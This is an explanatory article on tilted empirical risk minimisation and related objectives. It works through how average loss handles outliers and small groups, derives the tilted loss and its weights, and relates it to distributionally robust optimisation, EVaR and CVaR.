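# Tilted Empirical Risk Minimisation and Other Alternatives to Average Loss: Fairness, Robustness and Outliers

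## What does an average training loss fail to show?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way of training a machine-learning model, picks from the available models the one with the smallest average error on the training data. Tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM) and its relatives combine the same errors differently, giving more weight to the examples the model handles worst, or less weight to examples that look like mistakes in the data. The case for doing this depends on what the average leaves out.

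### The ordinary method

A model is a function that turns an input (a photograph, a loan application, the first half of a sentence) into a prediction. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. A straight line has two, its slope and intercept, while a large neural network has billions. The training data are examples, usually with known answers. A loss function compares one prediction with the right answer and returns a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. Numerical predictions usually use the squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the prediction and the right answer. For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, but training more often uses the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right label. A model that gave the right label a probability of 61% has a log loss of about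 0.5, and one that gave it 14% has a log loss of about 2.

People who build models want low loss on examples they have not seen yet. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $z$ for an example and $f(z;\theta)$ for the loss. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the source of the data, a probability distribution $P$:

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[f(z;\theta)]$$

Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, points out that under the crude right-or-wrong loss this is simply the probability of a wrong answer. Nobody knows $P$, though, so nobody can compute $F$. ERM puts the average over the $N$ training examples in its place and minimises that:

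$$F_N(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(z_i;\theta)$$

Vapnik gave an early general statement of empirical risk minimisation in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* and noted that least squares and maximum likelihood are both special cases of it.

If the training examples are independent draws from $P$, then for any fixed parameters the training average $F_N(\theta)$ is an unbiased estimate of the population risk $F(\theta)$, and it converges to $F(\theta)$ as $N$ grows, by the law of large numbers. *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this convergence to justify the average. But training does not keep the parameters fixed. It picks the ones that do best on these particular $N$ examples, so their training average tends to be lower than their population risk. Vapnik showed that ERM reliably approaches the best achievable risk as the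 data grow if and only if the largest gap between training average and population risk, over all candidate models, shrinks to zero.

The average also takes little compute to minimise. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and small steps against the gradient reduce the function. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the gradient of the loss on one randomly drawn training example is noisy but on average equals the gradient of the full objective. The same holds for a small random batch, so a training step can take the same compute with a billion examples as with a thousand. For most other ways of summarising a list of losses, a random batch does not give the right value on average. For example, the largest of the losses 0, 0, 0 and 2 is 2, but the largest loss in a randomly drawn batch of one is 0.5 on average.

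Two further terms describe how hard a function is to minimise. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, explains why this matters so much: at a point where the gradient of a convex function is zero, the function has reached its global minimum, so purely local information settles a global question. A function is smooth, in the sense used in optimisation, if its slope along any line cannot rise faster than some fixed rate, and that rate tells the algorithm how long a step it can safely take. Averaging preserves both properties. If every example's loss is convex and smooth, so is the mean. (The losses of neural networks are not convex in the parameters, and gradient methods often succeed on them anyway.)

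*Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls the expected loss "mathematically convenient and a reasonable default", which seems fair. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) traces the idea through the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1939 framed statistical problems as minimising an expected loss, to the learning theory that grew up around the perceptron, a simple classifier of the late 1950s. That theory counted right and wrong answers. When every loss is 0 or 1, an average of 0.25 means one mistake in four, so the average determines the entire distribution of losses. When losses can take more than two values, very different distributions can have the same average.

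### Three ways a good average misleads

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.5 on each of four people, and a second has losses of 0, 0, 0 and 2. Both average 0.5, so ERM ranks them equally. If these are log losses, the first model put about 61% on the right answer for everyone, while the second put 100% on the right answer for three people and about 14% for the fourth. If the loss of 2 fell to 1.96, the second model's average would drop to 0.49 and ERM would select it, though the fourth person would be about as badly off as before.

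Whether this is a failure depends on what the losses represent. Averaging treats one loss of 2 as equal to four losses of 0.5. That is appropriate if the losses are small sums of money and one company bears all of them, and Holland and Tanabe grant that a low average is sometimes what people want. But if each loss falls on a different patient, most people would say that a concentrated harm is worse than the same total harm spread across several patients. The average cannot reflect that judgement, because summing the losses discards information about how concentrated they are.

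Minimising average loss can also let one outlier move the model far from the rest of the data. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, fitted to five measurements with squared loss. The gradient of the loss on a measurement $x$ is $2(\theta - x)$, so each measurement's influence on $\theta$ is proportional to its distance from $\theta$, and the gradients sum to zero at the mean. For 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 the mean is 3. An example in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) replaces the last value with an arbitrary number $k$. If $k = 1490$, the mean is 300, far from all five measurements, while the median, the middle value, is still 3.

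ERM correctly minimises the average loss in this case. The average squared loss is about 354,000 at $\theta = 300$ and about 442,000 at $\theta = 3$. Moving from 3 to 300 raises the loss on each of the four ordinary points from 4 or less to about 88,000, but the loss on the fifth point falls by more than those four increases combined.

Statisticians measure an estimate's vulnerability to bad data by its breakdown point, which is roughly the fraction of a sample that has to go bad before the estimate can become arbitrarily bad. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) traces the concept to Donoho and Huber in 1983. The mean has the lowest possible breakdown point, since replacing a single observation can move it without limit. *A method for sparse and robust independent component analysis* (2025) explains that moving the median without limit requires corrupting half the sample.

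The last failure concerns groups. Let 98% of the users of some system belong to a majority group and 2% to a minority, and compare two models:

| | Loss for the 98% | Loss for the 2% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.138 |
| Model Q | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 |

ERM selects P. Moving to Q would cut the minority's loss by 1.85 and raise everyone else's by 0.05, but the average loss would still go up because the majority's loss has 49 times the weight of the minority's. The same thing happens when the groups are labels instead of people. If 2% of scans show a tumour, a classifier that answers "no tumour" every time is 98% accurate.

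Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the term representation disparity for a low population risk combined with a high risk for some small group. Their motivating example is speech recognition systems, which can have high overall accuracy but make many more errors on minority accents. They write the population as a mixture of $K$ groups with shares $\alpha_k$. The population risk is then the sum of each group's risk multiplied by its share, so a group with a small $\alpha_k$ has little effect on it. More data from the same source does not help, since the shares stay the same. The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) likewise warns that training on the expectation can produce "highly uneven performance" across subgroups. Often the builder cannot check for this because, as Liu and colleagues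 point out, the data may not record who belongs to which group.

### Why one correction cannot fit all three

The evenly spread losses and the small group are reasons to put more weight on high losses, while the wild measurement is a reason to put less. These adjustments can conflict on the same data. Hashimoto and colleagues consider estimating a single number under squared loss for two groups of users, one at −1 and the other at +1. With equal groups, the fitted value is 0 and both have a loss of 1. If the group at +1 makes up only 2% of users, the fitted value moves to −0.96, where the majority's loss is 0.0016 and the minority's is 3.84. The median, the obvious defence against wild points, protected the four ordinary measurements from the value 1490. Here the median is −1, which removes the small group's remaining influence and raises its loss to 4.

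A rule based only on the size of the losses cannot distinguish errors in the data from rare cases that matter. If 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1490 are people's ages, the last is a typing error, but if they are daily rainfall in millimetres, it may be the only great flood on record and the reason for building the model. *Tilted empirical risk minimization* (Li, 2021) makes this point about a plot of a fitted line with a few stray points, noting that in some applications the apparent outliers are minority samples that the model should fit. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses an objective with a setting that can either increase or reduce the influence of large losses. Choosing the direction requires knowledge of where the data came from.

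### Four kinds of remedy

*Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (Hu, Wang and Lyu, 2022) separates the individual loss, which scores one example, from the aggregate loss, which combines all the scores into one number. A training objective may also include constraints, and a penalty on complicated models to limit overfitting (learning quirks of the sample that new data will not share). Changing any of these parts, or the weights on the examples, is one way to try to address the failures above.

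Taking the largest loss instead of the average separates the two models in the four-person example, giving 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second. Averaging only the worst half of the losses gives 0.5 and 1. The tilted loss, which averages exponentials of the losses, is another way to combine them. Objectives that emphasise high losses act as if the data came from a less favourable distribution than the one observed, and KL divergence is a common measure of how much the two distributions differ. For weights $q_i$ compared with the original weights $p_i$, it is $\sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$, which is zero when the weights are the same and grows as they differ more. Giving the fourth person half the weight and the others a sixth each raises the second model's weighted average loss from 0.5 to 1, at a KL divergence of 0.14 from equal weights. Giving the fourth person all the weight raises it to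 2, at a divergence of 1.39.

Another option is to change the loss of each example and still take the average. If the loss is the absolute gap between prediction and truth instead of its square, a point's pull no longer grows with its distance, so the best single number for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1490 is the median, 3. However, the absolute loss is not smooth at zero. Holland and Tanabe describe the usual compromise in robust statistics, a loss that is nearly quadratic close to zero and grows linearly far from it. This option overlaps with the previous remedy, since squaring the four people's losses before averaging them would also distinguish the two models, with averages of 0.25 and 1.

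Fixed example weights keep the loss and the averaging but set in advance how much each example counts. If each group gets half the total weight, the weighted average loss is 1.05 for model P and 0.15 for model Q, which reverses the ranking in the table. This requires knowing which group each example belongs to. The weights also stay the same however well or badly the model serves the small group, whereas an objective such as the largest loss changes which losses count most as training goes on.

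Finally, one can keep the average as the goal and add constraints. A rule that no group's loss may exceed 0.5 excludes model P and leaves Q. Holland and Tanabe discuss a stricter version, in which every group's expected loss must equal the overall one. They consider exact equality unrealistic, so algorithms have to allow a small gap. Equality can also be a poor goal. In the example with groups at −1 and +1, the only number that gives both groups the same loss is 0. Choosing it lowers the loss for the 2% from 3.84 to 1 but raises the loss for the other 98% from 0.0016 to 1.

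## What is the tilted loss, and what does the tilt change?

Tilted empirical risk minimisation keeps the model, the data and the loss function of ERM and changes only the step that turns $N$ losses into one number. In place of the average it uses the tilted loss:

$$R(t;\theta) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{e^{\,t f(z_1;\theta)} + e^{\,t f(z_2;\theta)} + \dots + e^{\,t f(z_N;\theta)}}{N}$$

The tilt $t$ can be any number except 0 and is chosen before training. To compute the tilted loss, multiply each loss by $t$ and exponentiate, average the results, then take the natural logarithm and divide by $t$. With a positive tilt, the exponentials grow quickly with the loss, so high losses dominate the average. With a negative tilt, the exponential of a high loss is close to zero, so that loss hardly counts. The logarithm and division undo the exponentiation and the multiplication by $t$, so four losses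 of 0.5 have a tilted loss of 0.5 at every tilt.

Suppose a model's losses on four examples are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, with an average of 0.65. At $t = 1$ the exponentials are 1.105, 1.221, 1.350 and 7.389, which average 2.766, and the tilted loss is $\log 2.766$, or 1.018. At $t = -1$ the exponentials are 0.905, 0.819, 0.741 and 0.135, which average 0.650, and the tilted loss is $-\log 0.650$, or 0.431.

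If the losses are log losses, the four exponentials at $t = -1$ are the probabilities the model gave to the right answers, and $R(-1)$ is minus the logarithm of their ordinary mean, 65%. The average loss is minus the logarithm of their geometric mean, 52%, and $R(1)$ is minus the logarithm of their harmonic mean, 36%. A single small value lowers the harmonic mean most and the ordinary mean least. Li and colleagues state more generally that, for log losses, the average loss is a cross-entropy and the tilted loss is the Rényi cross-entropy of order $1 - t$.

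### From the minimum to the maximum

At $t = 0$ the formula reads 0/0, but it has a limit there. L'Hôpital's rule replaces the numerator and the denominator by their derivatives with respect to $t$. The denominator's derivative is 1, and the numerator's is

$$\frac{\sum_i f(z_i;\theta)\,e^{\,t f(z_i;\theta)}}{\sum_j e^{\,t f(z_j;\theta)}}$$

At $t = 0$ every exponential equals 1 and this is the average loss. ERM is therefore the case $t = 0$.

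For large positive tilts, let $M$ be the largest loss. The sum of the exponentials is at least $e^{tM}$, since it includes that term, and at most $N e^{tM}$. Dividing by $N$, taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$M - \frac{\log N}{t} \;\le\; R(t;\theta) \;\le\; M$$

and as $t$ grows the two sides meet at $M$. The same argument with a negative tilt puts $R(t;\theta)$ between the smallest loss and the smallest loss plus $\log N / |t|$, so it approaches the minimum as $t$ goes to minus infinity. In the table, the last four columns are the weights that the examples get in training, which the next part derives.

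| Tilt $t$ | $R(t)$ | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.3 | Loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.198 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.431 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.018 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.861 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

For a given tilt, how close the tilted loss comes to the maximum loss depends on the number of examples. With four examples and $t = 10$, the gap is at most 0.14. If one example in a million has a loss of 2.0 and all the others have 0.2, the tilted loss at $t = 10$ is only 0.62.

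Minimising the largest loss is a sensible, if pessimistic, training objective, but minimising the smallest loss is not, because a model can do so by fitting any one example perfectly. For the measurements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1490 in the previous section, an estimate equal to any of the five values, including 1490, makes the smallest squared loss zero. Negative tilts are therefore useful, if at all, only short of the extreme where the smallest loss alone counts.

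### The tilt as a set of weights

Training follows the gradient, so the effect of the tilt on a model shows up there. The derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument, times the derivative of the argument. Differentiating each exponential brings down a factor of $t$, which cancels the $1/t$ in front, and what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta R(t;\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\nabla_\theta f(z_i;\theta), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,t f(z_i;\theta)}}{\sum_j e^{\,t f(z_j;\theta)}}$$

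The gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual examples, with weights that sum to 1. ERM gives each of the four examples a weight of 0.25. At $t = 1$ the example with a loss of 2.0 gets 0.67, and at $t = -1$ it gets 0.05. The weights also change during training. If that example's loss drops to 0.3, its weight at $t = 1$ falls to 0.27.

Li and colleagues also write the weights as $w_i = \frac{1}{N} e^{\,t(f(z_i;\theta) - R(t;\theta))}$. With a positive tilt, an example therefore gets more than the equal weight $1/N$ exactly when its loss is above the tilted loss $R(t;\theta)$. At $t = 1$ the tilted loss is 1.018, and only the loss of 2.0 exceeds it.

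The ratio of two examples' weights is $e^{\,t(f_i - f_j)}$, which depends only on $t$ and the difference between their losses. At $t = 1$, an example with a loss of 2.0 gets about 5.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.3, and adding 10 to every loss would not change this. Switching the losses from dollars to cents, however, multiplies every difference by 100, so $t$ has to be divided by 100 to keep the same weights. Whether a tilt of 1 is large or small therefore depends on the scale of the losses, which makes $t$ harder to choose.

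Since the logarithm is an increasing function, minimising the tilted loss at a fixed positive $t$ selects the same model as minimising the average of $e^{\,t f}$. When $t$ is negative, dividing by $t$ reverses the sign, so minimising the tilted loss is equivalent to minimising the average of $1 - e^{-|t| f}$, a loss that never exceeds 1 however badly the model does on an example. The logarithm still helps in training because it keeps the weights $w_i$ from exceeding 1. Without it, the gradient of an example with a loss of 2.0 at $t = 10$ would be multiplied by $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million.

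### Small tilts and the variance

For a tilt close to zero, the tilted loss is approximately the average loss plus a multiple of the variance of the losses. Let $\mu$ be the average and $\sigma^2$ the variance, the average squared distance from $\mu$. Expanding each exponential as $1 + tf + t^2f^2/2$ and averaging gives $1 + t\mu + t^2(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)/2$, because the average of $f^2$ is $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$. Then $\log(1+x) \approx x - x^2/2$ removes the $\mu^2$ term, and dividing by $t$ leaves

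$$R(t;\theta) \approx \mu + \frac{t}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

The four losses have a variance of 0.6125, so the approximation is 0.956 at $t = 1$ and 0.344 at $t = -1$. The exact values are 1.018 and 0.431. Both approximations are too low because they leave out the next term in the series, which is $t^2/6$ times the average cubed deviation from the mean. The sign of this term does not depend on the sign of $t$. Here it is +0.09 at both tilts, and it is positive because the one unusual loss is far above the mean. At $t = 0.1$ the approximation is 0.681 and the exact value is 0.682. At $t = 10$ the approximation is 3.7, which is useless because it is larger than any of the four losses.

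Li and colleagues show that the tilted loss minus the average loss equals $1/t$ times the KL divergence of equal weights from the tilted weights. At $t = 1$, this difference is 0.368.

One reason to use the tilted loss instead of its approximation, the average plus a variance penalty, is that the penalty can make an improvement look bad. Suppose the model's loss on the first example falls from 0.1 to 0 and nothing else changes. With $t = 2$, the average plus the variance rises from 1.263 to 1.267 because the losses are now further apart, while the tilted loss falls from 1.347 to 1.345. The tilted loss always falls when one loss falls and the others stay the same, because every weight is positive.

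### Why the tilted loss never decreases in $t$

The values of $R(t)$ in the table rise from top to bottom, and they would for any list of losses. Write $\Lambda(t)$ for the logarithm of the average exponential, so that $R = \Lambda/t$. The quotient rule gives a slope of $(t\Lambda' - \Lambda)/t^2$, and $\Lambda'$ is the weighted average loss $\sum_i w_i f_i$. From the definition of the weights, $\log(N w_i) = t f_i - \Lambda$. Averaging this with the weights $w_i$ gives $t\Lambda' - \Lambda$ on the right and, on the left, the KL divergence of the tilted weights $w$ from equal weights $u$. So

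$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{1}{t^2}\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,u)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the slope is never negative either, and it is zero only when all the losses are equal. In the example, the slope at $t = 1$ is 0.387. Li and colleagues prove the result under assumptions about the form of the loss, but a fixed model doesn't need them, because the argument uses only the list of loss values.

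Every model's tilted loss rises with $t$, so the lowest value that any model can reach rises too. If one model has a final training loss of 1.0 at $t = 1$ and another has 0.6 at $t = 0$, we therefore can't tell from these losses which model is better.

### What the variance theorem proves

If a small positive tilt acts like a variance penalty, training with one ought to make the losses more even. To see why, suppose model A has the lowest average loss, and model B has the lowest sum of average loss and a positive multiple of the variance. A's average is no higher than B's, but its sum is no lower, so its variance must be at least as high as B's.

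Li and colleagues prove a related theorem for TERM itself. It concerns the model that minimises the tilted loss at some $t$, and the variance of that model's training losses under the tilted weights. If those weights are held fixed, training with a slightly larger $t$ lowers this variance. At $t = 0$ the weights are equal, so moving from ERM to a slightly positive tilt lowers the ordinary variance of the training losses.

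The theorem assumes a loss of the form $A(\theta) - \theta^\top T(x)$, where $A$ is a convex function of the parameters and $T(x)$ is a list of numbers computed from the example. This form comes from generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, in which the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. The curvature of every loss must lie between two positive constants, and no choice of parameters may make the gradients of all the examples zero at once. Every point where the gradient of the tilted loss is zero must either be a proper local minimum or have a direction in which the tilted loss decreases.

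Li and colleagues count the squared loss among the cases that the theorem covers, but it does not exactly match the form the theorem assumes. Half the squared distance between $\theta$ and $x$ is $\theta^2/2 - \theta x + x^2/2$, and the assumed form does not include the last term. ERM can ignore that term because it does not involve $\theta$, but under a tilt it is inside the exponential and changes the weights. This hardly matters for small tilts, since the argument about models A and B does not depend on the form of the loss.

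In the 2021 conference paper on TERM, Li stated a stronger version of the theorem, in which the ordinary variance falls as $t$ rises at every tilt, not only near zero. The proof multiplies matrices from different tilts and assumes the result can have only one sign, which is true for a model with one parameter but not in general. In the 2023 version, the matrices all belong to the same tilt, which makes the step valid but the theorem narrower.

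The stronger statement can fail outside the theorem's assumptions. Suppose one model has losses of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, and another has 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The first has the lower tilted loss at $t = 0$ and $t = 5$, but the second does at $t = 10$, because its largest loss is 0.9 instead of 1.0. The variance of the selected model's losses therefore rises with the tilt, from 0.092 to 0.16. A large tilt favours the model with the lower maximum loss, even if its losses have a higher variance.

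The 2021 paper also contains a theorem that, for positive tilts, increasing $t$ never increases the largest training loss or lowers the average. Its proof has the same weak step. The comparison with ERM doesn't depend on that step, because ERM has the lowest average training loss by definition. Any tilt that leads to a different model can at best match that average and will normally do worse.

None of these theorems applies to neural networks. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their experiments with networks as a reason to extend the theory. The condition on the gradients is the hardest to satisfy. A network large enough to fit every training example almost perfectly brings all the gradients close to zero. The losses are then nearly equal, so the weights are all nearly $1/N$ and the tilt has almost no effect.

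The variance in the theorem is that of the losses on the $N$ training examples, so it can fall while the losses on new examples stay as uneven as before. Li and colleagues suggest that lower variance might help a model generalise, and cite statistical bounds that place a sample average closer to the true expectation when the variance is small. Experiments are needed to show whether this benefit outweighs the higher average loss.

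### Where the idea comes from

Tilting is much older than machine learning. Tilting a probability distribution means multiplying the probability of each outcome $x$ by $e^{tx}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1. Actuaries call this the Esscher transform, after a 1932 paper. The weights $w_i$ come from applying the same operation to the training set, with equal starting probabilities and the loss in place of $x$.

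Statisticians use exponential tilting to simulate rare events. A standard normal variable exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000 draws, so estimating that probability by plain simulation takes a huge number of draws. Tilting the distribution with $t = 4$ moves its mean from 0 to 4 without changing its variance, so half of the draws exceed 4. Weighting each draw by the ratio of its original probability density to its tilted one corrects the estimate for the tilt.

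Chernoff bounds, which limit how often a quantity can be large, use the same exponentials. If a loss is at least $a$, then for positive $t$ its exponential is at least $e^{ta}$, so the fraction of such losses is at most the average exponential divided by $e^{ta}$, which equals $e^{-t(a - R(t))}$. For the four losses and $a = 2$, the true fraction is one in four, and the bound is 0.37 at $t = 1$ and 0.25 at $t = 10$.

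Two strands of work from 1972 are closer to TERM. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, studied sequences of decisions in which each action affects both the immediate reward and the probabilities of what happens next. Instead of the expected reward, they maximised the certain equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the decision maker would value as highly as the gamble. With constant sensitivity to risk, this is a tilted average of the rewards. For an even chance of 0 or 100 and a risk sensitivity of 0.01, the certain equivalent is about 38, compared with an expected reward of 50. The exponential is convenient because the exponential of a sum of rewards is a product, which an algorithm can build up one step at a time. They gave one procedure for processes of finite length and another for those that run indefinitely.

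In the same year Barry Kort and Dimitri Bertsekas published an exponential penalty for optimisation under constraints, which is tiny while a solution satisfies a constraint and grows steeply once it violates it. Xu (1999), in *Smoothing Method for Minimax Problems*, used this penalty in a method for minimising the largest of several functions, which is awkward because the maximum has a kink wherever one function overtakes another. For example, the larger of $\theta$ and $-\theta$ has a corner at zero, which the tilted version rounds off. Pee and Royset (2011), in *On Solving Large-Scale Finite Minimax Problems using Exponential Smoothing*, extended the approach to problems with many functions. Li and colleagues credit Pee and Royset with the gradient formula.

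In mathematical finance, the tilted loss of a whole distribution is called entropic risk and is used to measure how risky a position is. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) presents TERM as the finite-sample counterpart of entropic risk and writes the tilt as $\gamma$. The two can differ sharply. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the entropic risk is infinite for every $t$ of 1 or more, but the tilted loss of any finite sample is finite.

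Tilting had appeared in a few places in machine learning before TERM, including a 2013 method by Xueqin Wang and colleagues for regression with outliers, which corresponds to negative tilts of the squared loss. Tian Li, Ahmad Beirami, Maziar Sanjabi and Virginia Smith presented TERM at the ICLR conference in 2021 and published a longer version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Most earlier work had used one sign of $t$ for one purpose, and entropic risk normally uses a positive $t$. Li and her co-authors treated the whole range of $t$ as a single family, worked out how its solutions change with $t$, and tested it on problems including noisy labels and uneven performance across groups.

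## How does tilting relate to worst-case and tail objectives?

The weights in the gradient of the tilted loss also solve a worst-case problem. Suppose an adversary chooses how much each training example counts, and tries to maximize the weighted average loss minus a penalty for departing from equal weights. For a positive tilt, the maximum is the tilted loss. This result shows how TERM differs from the measures of bad outcomes used in finance and operations research.

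### The tilted loss as a worst case

Write $f_i$ for the loss on example $i$, $u$ for equal weights, $w$ for the tilted weights and $q$ for any other set of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The definition of the tilted weights rearranges to

$$f_i = R(t) + \frac{1}{t}\log(N w_i)$$

Average both sides with the weights $q$, then subtract $\frac{1}{t}\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)$, which is $\frac{1}{t}\sum_i q_i \log(N q_i)$. The factors of $N$ cancel and leave

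$$\sum_i q_i f_i - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u) = R(t) - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,w)$$

Since a KL divergence is never negative, for positive $t$ the right-hand side is at most $R(t)$, and it equals $R(t)$ when $q = w$:

$$R(t) = \max_q \left\{ \sum_i q_i f_i - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u) \right\}$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, published in 1975. For the earlier losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, with $t = 1$, equal weights give the adversary 0.65 with no penalty. Putting all the weight on the loss of 2.0 incurs a penalty of $\log 4$, or about 1.386, which leaves 0.614. The tilted weights raise the expected loss to about 1.40 for a penalty of about 0.39, and the difference is the tilted loss, 1.018. The penalty is scaled by $1/t$, so a large tilt lets the adversary concentrate on the worst example with little penalty, while a tilt near zero keeps the weights close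 to equal.

With a negative tilt, $-1/t$ is positive and the same identity shows that $R(t)$ is a minimum:

$$R(t) = \min_q \left\{ \sum_i q_i f_i + \frac{1}{|t|}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u) \right\}$$

*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) sets out both versions. When $t$ is negative, the adversary becomes an ally that lowers the loss by moving weight away from the examples the model handles badly. At $t = -1$, this reduces the expected loss to 0.29 and adds a penalty of 0.14, for a total of 0.43. Training then chooses the model and the weights together to make the loss small. Nothing in the objective prevents examples from losing weight when they are merely difficult.

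An adversary of this kind can only reweight examples that are already in the data. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) calls this a blind spot because an outcome with zero probability under the reference distribution has no effect on the result, however bad it would be. For example, if a training set contains no patients over 80, tilting cannot improve the model for them by giving them more weight.

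### A price or a budget

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model whose worst expected loss over a set of possible distributions is lowest. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the field to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In machine learning, the set usually contains all distributions within some distance of the training data. TERM with a positive tilt is a softer version that allows distributions at any distance but penalises them more the further they are from the training data.

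Suppose the adversary instead has a budget and may use any weights with $\mathrm{KL}(q\|u) \le \rho$. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, every such $q$ and every positive $t$ satisfy

$$\sum_i q_i f_i \;\le\; R(t) + \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u) \;\le\; R(t) + \frac{\rho}{t}$$

The worst case is therefore no higher than the smallest value of $R(t) + \rho/t$. To see that it reaches this value, recall that the slope of $R(t)$ is $\mathrm{KL}(w\|u)/t^2$. The slope of $R(t) + \rho/t$ is then

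$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,u) - \rho}{t^2}$$

As $t$ grows, the tilted weights move steadily further from equal weights, so the slope starts negative and crosses zero at the tilt $t^*$ where the tilted weights use up exactly the budget. At that tilt both inequalities become equalities for $q = w$. Hence

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)\le\rho}\ \sum_i q_i f_i = \min_{t>0}\left\{ R(t) + \frac{\rho}{t} \right\}$$

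If the budget is large enough to put all the weight on the largest loss, the slope never reaches zero and the worst case is that loss. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of $\lambda = 1/t$, the penalty per unit of divergence.

Setting $\rho = \log(1/\alpha)$, for a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, gives the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the budget $\rho$ is 0.693, and for the four losses the best tilt is about 1.42 and the EVaR is about 1.66. The adversary puts 81% of the weight on the loss of 2.0.

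Li and colleagues point out that minimising EVaR over models is the same as solving TERM at some tilt that $\alpha$ determines implicitly. But under EVaR the tilt adjusts to the losses. Halving all four losses lowers the weight on the worst example from 0.67 to 0.45 at a fixed tilt of 1. Under EVaR, the best tilt doubles to 2.84 and the weight stays at 0.81, so the weight does not depend on the units of the loss.

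The size of the budget depends on what it is meant to guard against. For a small $\rho$, the mean-variance approximation $R(t) \approx \mu + t\sigma^2/2$ gives a worst case of about $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$. With $\rho = 1.35/N$ this is $\mu + 1.64\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, the usual one-sided 95% confidence limit for a mean. A budget that shrinks like $1/N$ therefore guards against sampling error, and the survey reports formal guarantees of this kind for several measures of distance. A fixed budget such as $\log(1/\alpha)$ guards against a future mixture of cases that differs from the one in the data.

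### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest threshold such that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses exceed it. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is a median, and for the four losses it is 0.2, because two of the four are higher. VaR does not measure how far those two losses exceed it. If the loss of 2.0 became 200, the VaR would still be 0.2.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses. Here the worst half is 0.3 and 2.0, so the CVaR is 1.15. The usual formula, from R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, does not require sorting the losses:

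$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i \max(f_i - c,\, 0) \right\}$$

At $c = 0.3$ this is $0.3 + 2 \times 1.7/4 = 1.15$, and at $c = 1$ it is 1.5. A small increase in $c$ raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times the fraction of losses above $c$, divided by $\alpha$. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses exceed $c$, so the minimum is at the VaR.

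CVaR is also a worst case. Agrawal, Doko and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time*, give both forms, although for rewards instead of losses. In the worst-case form the adversary may multiply the weight of any example by at most $1/\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\left\{ \sum_i q_i f_i \;:\; q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N} \right\}$$

For any allowed $q$ and any $c$, the weighted average of the losses is at most $c$ plus the weighted average of the excesses $\max(f_i - c, 0)$. Because the weights are capped, that second average is at most the last term of the minimisation formula. Equality holds when $c$ is the VaR and every loss above it gets the maximum weight. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the cap is 0.5, so the adversary puts half the weight on 0.3 and half on 2.0. Any group containing at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples has an average loss no higher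 than the CVaR, since equal weights within the group respect the cap.

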